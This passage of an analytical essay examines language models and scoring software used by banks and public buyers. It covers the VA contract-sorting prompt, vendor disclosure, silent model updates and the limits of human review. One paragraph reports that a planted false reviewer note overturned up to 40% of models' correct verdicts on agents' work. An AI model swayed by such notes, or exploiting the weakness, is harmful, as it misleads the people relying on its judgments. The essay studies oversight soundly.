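Style accounts for most of the preference. The screening models rewarded letters that stayed close to the wording of the job advertisement and, to a lesser degree, letters that were easy to read. These measurable features explained almost as much of the remaining differences in scores as the writer's identity did. A human recruiter might like the same features, and an employer could reasonably decide to reward them, but an employer who asks for the best-qualified candidates hasn't decided to favour those who can pay for a better writing tool.

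The candidates had not applied for these jobs, and no human recruiter judged how good they were. More importantly for gatekeepers of money, the evidence is about hiring, not lending or contracts. The nurse's loan file consists mainly of numbers and records, and the CV result suggests that such hard facts leave less room for style. The cleaning firm's bid is much closer to a cover letter because it includes a written account of how the firm would clean the schools. A city that let a model score that account could end up rewarding the bidder's software.

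A remark in the file can have a similar effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) had models judge whether software agents had completed their tasks. A false note from an earlier reviewer overturned up to 40% of the models' correct verdicts, even when the models had gathered the decisive evidence themselves. An analyst's old note that a customer "looks suspicious" might likewise overturn a model's correct verdict on that customer.

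### Evidence from public funding

The closest evidence on bids comes from Portugal, where small companies applied for a share of 32 million euros to expand abroad. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, gave GPT-4o the same guidelines the human reviewers followed. The model summarised applications of more than 50 pages and proposed scores for some sections, while the reviewers kept the final decision.

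One task was to pick out valid activities in an application and label them as marketing or organisational. The team tested this on 764 past applications that people had reviewed without AI. The model agreed with the reviewers about 70% of the time, and more often with the companies that had applied. The model and the reviewers disagreed even though they had the same written guidelines. Perhaps the model gave more credit to the applicants' own descriptions than the reviewers did. That would be a problem for a public buyer, because bidders describe their plans in whatever way suits them.

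The tool also changed what the reviewers wrote. On a scale where 1 means practically identical, the similarity between their summaries and the model's rose from 0.77 before they used the tool to 0.99 afterwards, although the second figure comes from only eleven applications. Marques and colleagues see this as welcome standardisation, and it may well be. But a summary adopted from the model is no longer an independent record of the application, so nobody can use it to find the model's mistakes.

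A second Portuguese scheme used GPT-4o for the much simpler task of comparing invoices with the amounts homeowners claimed for insulation and new windows. Reviewers worked about 20% faster, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. The researchers suggest that fewer appeals could mean fewer errors. One would expect written rules to work best in a scheme like this, where the guidelines were strict and the facts were on paper.

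Neither scheme tested whether a model prefers bids written by certain models. There is also some older evidence that models grade legal work differently from officials. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models took the entrance exam for the Polish chamber that hears procurement appeals. They did well on the multiple-choice questions, but all failed the written judgment. Other models that graded the answers often disagreed with the official examiners. Today's models are much stronger and might pass, but a buyer would still have to compare their grades with those of the people responsible for the award.

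### The veterans' contracts

In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to former soldiers, had tens of thousands of contracts. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, was given the job of sorting them. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. Lavingia started on 17 March and wrote the first version of his sorting tool the next day.

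The tool sent a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, with written instructions to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel it. The main test was whether the work directly supported patient care. ProPublica obtained the instructions and asked experts in AI and procurement to review them. The instructions did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits" or explain how to judge whether a price was reasonable.

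These gaps led to errors. The prompt, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, classified health-care IT infrastructure directly supporting patient care as *not* munchable. The model nevertheless marked internet service for cancellation, with the explanation that it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also marked a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, though it had found no information about that contract. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

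Lavingia revised the prompt, but the only clarifications that dealt with past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to mark. He recalled that someone at DOGE had probably complained, "It's not being aggressive enough." A correction process that responds to only one kind of error will move the criteria in one direction, much as selective labels do in lending.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them among those the department had cancelled. This doesn't prove that the tool caused those cancellations. The department had already announced 585 other cancellations on 5 March, almost two weeks before Lavingia wrote any code (Department of Veterans Affairs, *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts*, 2025). It also said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed every decision. Lavingia agreed that people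 made the final choice and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

### Whether one engineer's prompt is an accountable norm

The prompt was arguably an accountable norm. The president answers to voters, and the review was his policy. Lavingia put that policy into words, as staff do for every elected official, and passed the results to employees of the department, whose press secretary praised the exercise. Lavingia also published the code, with Musk's approval, so anyone could read the criteria, unlike those a bank applies to its applicants.

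But the president's order did not cover internet service or ceiling lifts specifically. Lavingia wrote the decisive words, and nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that anyone responsible for veterans' care approved them before the model applied them. Coglianese, who has argued that algorithms are lawful because officials specify their goals, was one of the experts who read the prompt. He said that knowing which work the department could do itself requires "a very sophisticated understanding of medical care" and of the institution, which the model did not have. The prompt did not supply that understanding either. His general argument depends on an official knowing enough to specify the goal, but Lavingia was a newcomer and specified it in a day.

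The prompt was therefore a written rule whose most important terms were not based on an accountable norm. The man who wrote it could not have answered for the result to Congress or a court, and he left after less than two months. Where his wording changed the working criteria, the changes were drift, even though a person had chosen every word. They would have become authorised if an official responsible for the contracts had read the prompt, checked its effect on a sample of contracts and accepted it.

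The department seems to have had a better text available. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), which summarizes a later review by the department's inspector general, staff had a questionnaire that asked whether a contract provided direct care to veterans or required skills the department couldn't hire. The deadlines left too little time to use it properly. On 21 February, weeks before the tool existed, officials received 1,049 contract actions to review in under eleven hours, so reviews were poor even without a language model.

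The inspector general's review covered the whole campaign, not just the contracts the tool had marked. It valued the cancelled contracts at $1.1 billion, while the department had first reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). Congress can hardly hold officials to account with figures that inaccurate. Yet the department generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts, according to Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*. Those requirements govern how the government ends a contract but leave it wide discretion over which contracts to end, so officials could follow them whatever the tool's prompt said.

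One advantage of writing the criteria as a prompt was that outside experts could trace the mistaken decision about internet service to particular lines of the instructions, which nobody could do with the weights of a scoring model. Contractors also found the published code useful, and some wrote to Lavingia to learn how to keep their contracts.

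## What vendors disclose and what buyers can check

Buyers of commercial software rarely see as much as Lavingia published about the veterans' contracts tool. Suppose the nurse's bank stops building its own scoring model and rents one from a vendor. The bank's written policy still refers to "ability to repay", but it now sends each application to the vendor's software and gets back a score. To tell whether the scores still follow the policy, the bank needs to know six things.

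| What the bank needs to know | Why it matters for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Target | A model that predicts any late payment refuses different people from one that predicts default |
| Inputs | The vendor may use facts that the bank's policy excludes, such as her neighbourhood |
| Training data | Borrowers from another region or decade may not resemble her |
| Test results | A good overall figure can hide poor predictions for people new to their jobs |
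| Version history | Without it, the bank can't find out which version refused her |
| Notice of changes | Without it, nobody at the bank can review a new version before it goes into use |

A vendor can describe the model's target, inputs, training data and test results once, before the bank signs the contract. The bank needs the version history and notice of changes for as long as it uses the model.

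### Thirty-nine fact sheets

Commercial vendors supplied over half of the AI tools that US federal agencies used, according to a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters quoted in *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024). State and local governments have even less capacity to build their own. Many of them belong to the GovAI Coalition, which asks vendors to complete a standard fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions about their product.

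In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the vendor interviewees, a chief executive and a chief technology officer, worked on software that evaluates proposals, the kind of product a city might use to score the cleaning firm's bid.

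Two researchers scored the sheets from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed. On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score, meaning they gave little or no relevant information. One vendor wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one sheets reported no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. The figures that vendors did give were hard to interpret. A buyer can learn little from "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without the test questions, and no vendor reported results on a public data set. One vendor said its updates occurred "frequently".

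The sheets were better at explaining what each product was for, and 16 got the top score on this. A city could therefore learn from them whether a product was meant for its problem, but it could seldom learn whether the product worked.

### Why vendors hold back

The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable register, so a sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product, and several vendors treated it as advertising. Competitors can read it too. Vendors expected even their private answers to a city to become public under records laws. "Everything's FOIAed," said one, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without legal departments worried most.

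Some vendors couldn't answer because they had built their products on another company's language model, and that company hadn't told them what data it used. A city can fix this with a stricter contract only if the vendor can get the same terms from its own supplier.

Buyers are also partly to blame. One official told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming," and wanted to know only how the product would solve the problem. The coalition mainly checks that sheets are complete, not that they are accurate.

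Kuehnert and colleagues found from interviews that vendors disclose more within a working relationship. One official described a vendor that gave frank but imperfect answers because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". The researchers therefore recommend using the sheet to start a conversation, and relying on audits, trials and testing to judge quality. They did not compare what vendors disclosed before and after a relationship formed. Bidders and voters cannot see what a city learns in confidence.

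The fact sheets are voluntary and mostly concern local government. A large bank can demand more under a confidentiality agreement, so the figure of 22 in 39 doesn't show how much banks find out. A small bank that rents the same model as its competitors is probably in a position more like a city's.

### Buying a system as making policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argued that a government agency often makes policy without realizing it when it buys such a system. Their main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate whether offenders would commit further crimes. One defendant, Loomis, challenged it, partly over its treatment of gender. The state replied that the software gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each offender with others of the same gender. In 2017 the federal government's lawyer urged the Supreme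 Court not to take the case, in part because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had deliberated about how the software should account for gender, and the state had apparently left that decision to the vendor.

They start from the fact that someone has to choose what a system predicts, which data it learns from and how to weigh false alarms against missed cases. Officials used to make such choices, either in regulations or case by case. When an American agency writes a regulation, it usually has to take public comment and give reasons, but purchases are largely exempt. Procurement law protects other values, such as price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. An agency can therefore adopt a vendor's choices without anyone accountable having considered them, and if the system keeps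 learning, the policy changes with it.

Officials authorise the use of a product when they buy it, but they don't authorise criteria that no official has examined. Those criteria have already drifted when the system goes live, like a programmer's unread additions to the tender rules.

The records that Mulligan and Bamberger cite suggest that few officials could have examined the algorithms their agencies used. In a 2018 study, the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both the algorithm, including the weight on each factor, and substantial detail about its development. Most public bodies had no record even of the problem the model was supposed to solve or of how they would measure success. The recent fact sheets are better at stating a model's purpose, but they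 come from vendors that chose to complete them.

A city can't hold a public hearing on every design choice in the systems it buys. Mulligan and Bamberger would reserve the fuller process for choices that limit an agency's later discretion or involve value judgements. For the cleaning contract, the city would have to debate how the software scores quality but not how it stores certificates. They also proposed expert teams that several agencies could share, and "contestable design", which shows users the choices built into a system and lets them object. According to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, AI proposals may bypass the usual solicitation, so some purchases get less scrutiny than an ordinary tender.

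### Models that change without notice

Even a full disclosure can go out of date. Many products use a language model run by another company, which can change the model without changing its name. Unlike drift from a bank's own retraining, this change can happen without the bank knowing.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses where customers' software sends requests for a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words, or pieces of words, in its reply. These probabilities normally fluctuate a little, but a sudden, large and lasting shift suggests that the provider has changed the model or the equipment it runs on.

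The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or nearly one per endpoint per year. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

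The providers have not confirmed these suspected changes, and some may have had no effect on anyone's decisions. One looked like a superficial change in how the software splits text into pieces. But the test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at the prices the researchers used, so a bank could run it as an alarm and investigate when it goes off. The test works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large marketplace. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's replies. It finds prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, so even a tiny change in the model alters how often each one appears.

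### How much an update changes

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured how decisions change when a new model version replaces an old one. They had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals with the same instructions, then compared which proposals scored in the top 30%. Because scores also vary when the same version runs twice, they measured that variation separately.

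| Update | How the scores changed | Share of the top 30% that changed | Points above a rerun of the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient at all levels of quality | 37% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | 39% | 35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | 59% | 14 |

A buyer can partly correct for a model that has become more lenient overall by moving the cut-off, but if the model now ranks the proposals differently, the buyer has to keep the old version or score everything again. The new Mistral model was unusable for this task, but it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading these one at a time might not have noticed the problem. If a city used such a model to score the quality of bids, nearly every bidder would tie and price would decide the contract.

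Findings about research proposals may not apply to tenders, but essay marking shows similar instability. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models before and after five version updates. Strictness changed with every update, but in no consistent direction. Agreement with human markers rose after two updates, fell after two and showed no clear change after the remaining one.

The evidence on financial tasks mostly concerns differences between models and between repeated runs. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) gave five models the same tasks 16 times under each set of conditions, with the randomness setting at zero. The tasks included answering questions about banks' annual reports and writing database queries. The two smallest models produced identical text every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded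 that banks should use small models for regulated work. Results from one very large model are too little evidence for that conclusion, and their measure counts harmless changes of wording as failures. They also work for IBM, which makes one of the two models that did best.

In a later study, *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) reran artificial compliance cases and found that in some, the model used the same tools in the same order but reached a different decision. A bank therefore has to run each test case several times before it blames an update for a changed result. Neither study compares an old version of a model with its replacement, so neither shows how many loan or compliance decisions a typical update would change.

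### Testing from the outside

Supporters of bought systems can reply that banks could never observe their loan officers' thinking either, and supervised them by looking at their decisions. A buyer can treat software the same way through black-box testing, which means giving it cases and checking the results.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three American bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods. It recommends that banks still learn how a vendor's model works and how well it performs, and compare its output with real outcomes. The guidance is not enforceable and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, which includes the language models that apply written policies. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the same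 reform withdrew older guidance on credit scoring and on models that detect money laundering. The OCC, which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

Comparing scores with outcomes would not reveal that the vendor had replaced model A with the equally accurate model B. The bank could detect that swap by running a fixed set of applications through the model, as with its own retrained models, but smaller changes are harder to detect. If an update changes the outcome for a share *q* of applicants, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen test cases is affected is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1%, or 1,000 people a year at a bank with 100,000 applicants, the bank would miss the change 13% of the time with 200 test cases and less than 1% of the time with 500.

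Test cases that are too easy can also understate how many decisions a new model version would change. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two versions put 12.5% of the 48 test proposals on different sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the full pool. Half of the test proposals were deliberately sound or flawed, which may be why fewer of them crossed the cut-off. The small test still correctly showed that the problem was a general shift in strictness.

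A bank should therefore include many real applications near its cut-off in its tests. It can't test only the cases the model is likely to get wrong after an update, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that works across models. The bank should also keep its test cases secret from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the model to pass them.

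### Contracts and certificates

A buyer with a right to advance notice of changes can test a new version before it takes effect. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the US government, proposed such a right in March 2026. Its draft clause would have required contractors to report certain changes to their AI systems and allowed the government to suspend a system that performed badly, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*.

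After industry objected, GSA issued a revised draft of the clause in June. According to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026), the revision covers only language models that process government data, but sets more detailed duties for the contractors it covers. It would not cover a conventional scoring model. It also exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause was still a proposal in August, when contractors submitted comments.

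Vendors give notice only of changes they know about and consider important enough to report. If a supplier changes a model without telling the vendor, the vendor can't report it. A right to audit gives the buyer more information, because the buyer's experts can inspect training data, test records and the version log. They could find a forbidden input that a few hundred test cases would never expose. But an audit describes the system only on the day of the visit, and the buyer needs staff who understand what they are inspecting. It also excludes the vendor's suppliers unless the contract covers them.

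Buyers without such staff often rely on outside certificates. Kuehnert and colleagues found agencies using SOC 2 reports and ISO standards, which cover matters such as a company's security practices, as a rough sign of quality. These certificates can reveal that a vendor handles data carelessly, but they don't show whether the model follows the bank's lending policy, and no comparable certificate exists for a model's behaviour or bias.

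A buyer's surest protection against silent updates is to hold a copy of the model. A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers decides when to replace it. For models on a provider's servers, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of automated peer review, recommends fixing the version and checking any cut-off against current human decisions whenever the version changes. Customers can often choose a fixed version, but they can't easily verify that the provider keeps it fixed. Holding a model doesn't reveal what data went into it, so the bank would still have to test it for unwanted criteria.

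### When many lenders use one vendor

A wrongly refused applicant can usually try another lender. Suppose three lenders each refuse 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only 0.1% of those applicants. If they rent the same model and use the same cut-off, all three will refuse the same 10%. Real lenders with separate models still fall between these figures, since many of them use the same credit records.

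A shared model can also change for all its users at once. Upstart's model was assessing borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions when it tightened in the summer of 2025. The marketplace still made 428,056 loans that quarter. In its written results, Upstart quoted its chief executive as saying the platform was "performing exactly as designed". The same day, he admitted to analysts that the model might be overreacting, which a bank that read only the written statement would have missed.

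The Federal Reserve guidance recommends that a bank consider whether several of its models depend on the same data or methods. That doesn't help when a hundred lenders share one model, because each lender sees only its own applicants. The vendor can see the model's effect across all the lenders, and so could a supervisor that collected their results.

Sharing a vendor has advantages too, since one correction reaches every lender. The lenders could also share the work of testing. If 100 banks each made up 50 applications, they would have 5,000 cases to run on every new version, far more than a small bank could prepare alone. Because the applications would be invented, the banks wouldn't have to reveal anything about their customers.

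## Whether human reviewers catch errors

A bank that learns little from its vendor may still feel safe because its own staff review the output, as the analyst does with the importer's held payment. Human oversight means review by a person who can understand, override or stop the system's decisions. It includes three tasks. The first is to correct single cases, such as a refusal based on a wrong income figure. The second is to notice patterns across cases, such as a new version refusing almost everyone who recently changed jobs. The third is to stop the system, when necessary, until the bank knows what went wrong.

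| | Correcting one case | Noticing a pattern | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes for every file | Days for each random sample | Little, but immediately |
| Information | The file, plus facts the software lacked | Results for many cases, including older ones | Current error figures and an agreed limit |
| Skill | Knowing the policy and the software's usual mistakes | Statistics | Judging whether the fault does more harm than a halt |
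| Authority | To change the outcome without a penalty | To pull any file and report to management | To halt a system that earns the bank money |

An employee who approves individual files may be good at correcting them, but sees too few to notice a small rise in the error rate and is unlikely to have the power to switch off software that handles all of the day's applications.

### How much time review takes

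Suppose the bank's software makes 10,000 decisions a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 167 hours, so the bank would need 21 reviewers working eight hours a day without a break. In a minute, a reviewer can compare the income on a form with a payslip, but does not have time to phone an employer or find out why a credit record lists the same debt twice.

Reviewers at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County work at a slower pace but can still miss errors. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue the borrowers there, and only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. When a borrower doesn't respond, the court can order payment by default judgment, but its staff must first check more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that staff spend about four minutes on each case,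 although a file averages 55 pages.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, in 4% of the cases, and errors that should have reduced the amount in 10%. They also sampled 92 requests regardless of outcome and found that the court had granted all of them, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment. Even at the court's pace of four minutes per case, the bank would need 83 reviewers.

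### What random samples reveal

Suppose 2% of the bank's decisions are wrong because the software misreads a document or misapplies the policy, and a new version raises this to 3%. Errors rise from 200 a day to 300, so each of the 21 reviewers gets about 14 a day instead of about 10. A reviewer who catches a quarter of them would find three or four a day instead of two or three, and would have no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

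Adding up everyone's corrections doesn't solve the problem, because the total also depends on how carefully people look. Reviewers who catch a quarter of 200 daily errors make 50 corrections. If errors rise to 300 a day and the reviewers become less careful and catch only a sixth, they still make 50, and the bank's report would show no change.

A random sample can reveal the rise if a few people check the selected files thoroughly, without first seeing what the software decided. The number of files they need is

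*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)]² ≈ 1,400.

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, and the 0.84 gives the bank an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 3%. A sample of 1,400 would contain about 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at 3%, so the bank could investigate if it found 37 or more. At ten minutes per file, the 21 reviewers could check the whole sample in about a day and a half.

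This calculation assumes that the bank already knows the old rate. If it has to estimate the old rate too, it needs about 3,000 files from before the change and 3,000 from after. It would also need a separate sample for any small group it worries about, because if nurses make up 1% of applicants, a general sample of 1,400 contains only about 14 of them.

Reviewers also need a definition of an error. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a reviewer of credit applications has no more information about the future than the model has. A careful reviewer can therefore establish whether the software used the right facts and followed the written policy, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank can learn that only by making trial loans.

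### What it takes to stop a system

If the bank finds a serious fault and turns the software off, 21 reviewers who spend ten minutes on each application can decide about 1,000 of the 10,000 applications that arrive each day. The other 9,000 applicants have to wait. A manager who knows this will hesitate to halt the system over a fault that affects one applicant in a hundred, even with full authority to halt it.

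The decision to stop the software is easier if the bank has kept the previous version of the model, because it can return to that version while it investigates. It can also switch off only part of the system, for instance by sending every applicant with short job tenure to a person. The bank has to prepare for both options before anything goes wrong. The experiments on oversight offer little help here, because they test whether people correct individual decisions, not whether anyone would stop the software.

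### Deferring to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice even when other information shows it is wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied it with 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants predicted how American high-school pupils had ranked on a maths test. For each pupil, they saw a short profile and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. They knew both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

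In the experiment, 184 of the participants could adjust the recommendations. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and they made smaller changes when they did. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions worse.

These reviewers were poorly placed to help because they had no information beyond the profile, which the model had already used in full, and nobody told them how their earlier predictions had turned out. Sele and Chugunova accept that the result will depend on the reviewer's expertise, the quality of the software and access to its inputs. But a loan reviewer also gets little feedback, since defaults take months or years to appear and wrongful refusals stay hidden.

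The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier played a lending game, deciding how much of a borrowed sum to return, and had added up numbers against the clock. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had returned more money or solved more sums.

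Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from one of two models, which the researchers described to them openly. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The "fair" model used neither. The professionals followed both models equally often, although they knew that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

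When either model graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, but the grades still shifted their decisions. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those who saw the generic model's grades discriminated against women. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality, because people overrode the model partly to suit their own preferences. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

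In a credit department, unlike in the experiment's game about returning borrowed money, a manager may check the reviewer's work. But the interviews that followed the experiment suggest that the department would have problems of its own. The 13 professionals who took part put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

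The timing of the software's advice also affects reviewers' judgments. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants in simulated cases, with advice from a supposed AI system either before or after they formed their own view. Wrong advice made their judgments worse, especially when it came first. A bank could therefore have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the software's. This takes too long for 10,000 files a day, but it is practical for a sample.

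### Adding what the software lacks

Reviewers do better when they can check the advice quickly. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students to review default judgments and gave each student twelve real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, also saw recommendations from a language-model tool that quoted the passages in the file supporting each recommendation. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time.

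In a few cases the students relied too much on the tool and accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without it had judged correctly. But they caught most of the tool's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the tool alone, although differences that small could be due to chance. The quotations probably helped, since a student can compare a quoted date with the original page in seconds. A reviewer who sees only that the nurse's risk of default is 10.9% can't check that figure in the same way.

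Time and a checklist may matter as much as the tool. Students without the tool rejected eight of the eleven cases that had defects serious enough to prevent judgment, and students with it rejected nine. The court had rejected none of its six such cases. The students had more than twice as long per case as the court's staff, and they had a list of requirements to work through. But without the tool, they also wrongly reported such a defect in 18% of the cases that had none, so they seemed more vigilant partly because they were too suspicious.

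Reviewers can also correct software when they have information it lacks. In an American county, teams of about five social workers decide within minutes which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in which the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for some families. The score used past records to predict how likely a child was to enter foster care. Where the teams had access to it, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although the overall investigation rate stayed the same.

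Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation, which the algorithm had no data on. The workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large when teams had the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

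Grimon and Mills also found that the teams with the tool probably protected children better and treated groups more equally than the algorithm would have alone. They had to estimate this because legal and practical constraints ruled out a trial in which the algorithm decided by itself. The result is encouraging, but it depends on assumptions about what would have happened to families that nobody investigated.

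The most relevant evidence on drift comes from college admissions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two equally accurate models that predicted whether a selective American university would admit an applicant. The models were trained on slightly different past data, and they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Applicants were hardly more likely to get in when the officer saw the more favourable of their two scores.

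If the nurse's bank had officers like these, replacing model A with model B might have changed few decisions. But the admissions officers may have paid the score little attention, since they also read essays and recommendation letters and the university used no cut-off. The experiment also shows only that their decisions didn't depend on which model the university used, not whether those decisions were good.

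A credit officer could add similar knowledge in unclear cases, such as the fact that the nurse left one hospital for another and was never out of work. The research institute HIIG studied how front-desk staff and risk analysts work with credit models and considers human judgment indispensable when a case is ambiguous. This suggests sending reviewers only the cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues compared two ways of doing so under British law. The software can hide its prediction and let the reviewer decide alone, or show the prediction with a warning.

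Models' predictions tend to be less certain for groups with thin credit histories. If the software hid uncertain predictions, applicants from these groups would more often face a slower decision that depended on which officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues therefore think the warning is legally safer, but they say its effect on the quality of decisions is uncertain.

Extra knowledge doesn't guarantee better decisions. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override the recommended default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable White ones. Some mortgage lenders similarly overrode Desktop Underwriter to reject minority applicants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes another study, of 62 judges, in which some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to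 release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm jailed more people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

### Whether attention fades

Critics of automated gatekeepers often claim that reviewers stop looking after enough routine cases. To measure this, someone would have to follow the same reviewers for months or years and record what share of errors they catch. The experiments described here can't do that. The law students, for example, worked for one four-hour session, including training.

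The closest field evidence comes from judges who were given risk scores. In Virginia, judges used the scores in sentencing less as time went on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should ease fears of automation bias, though they also call for more studies that follow overrides over time. They report that in the first randomised field trial of such scores, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and the scores made no significant difference to errors about who would reoffend. Grimon and Mills point out that an analysis of that trial covered only one judge.

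Judges who use a score less are not necessarily catching its mistakes, and their behavior is weak evidence of how compliance analysts behave. Judges are independent and give their decisions in public, while an analyst may have hundreds of alerts to clear before the end of the day. The Portuguese funding reviewers were in a position closer to the analyst's, and in a small sample their summaries became almost identical to the language model's.

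It is therefore reasonable to infer from short experiments and heavy workloads that reviewers' attention fades in banks, but nobody in this research has measured it. A bank could do so fairly cheaply by adding files with known errors to each reviewer's queue every month and recording what share the reviewer catches. If the share fell from 60% in January to 30% in June, the bank would know that attention had faded, even if the number of corrections in real files had hardly changed.

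### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, reverse or disregard an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

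The Act provides for human reviewers to correct cases, notice patterns and stop the system, but it sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors they must catch. It also doesn't require a person to approve every loan.

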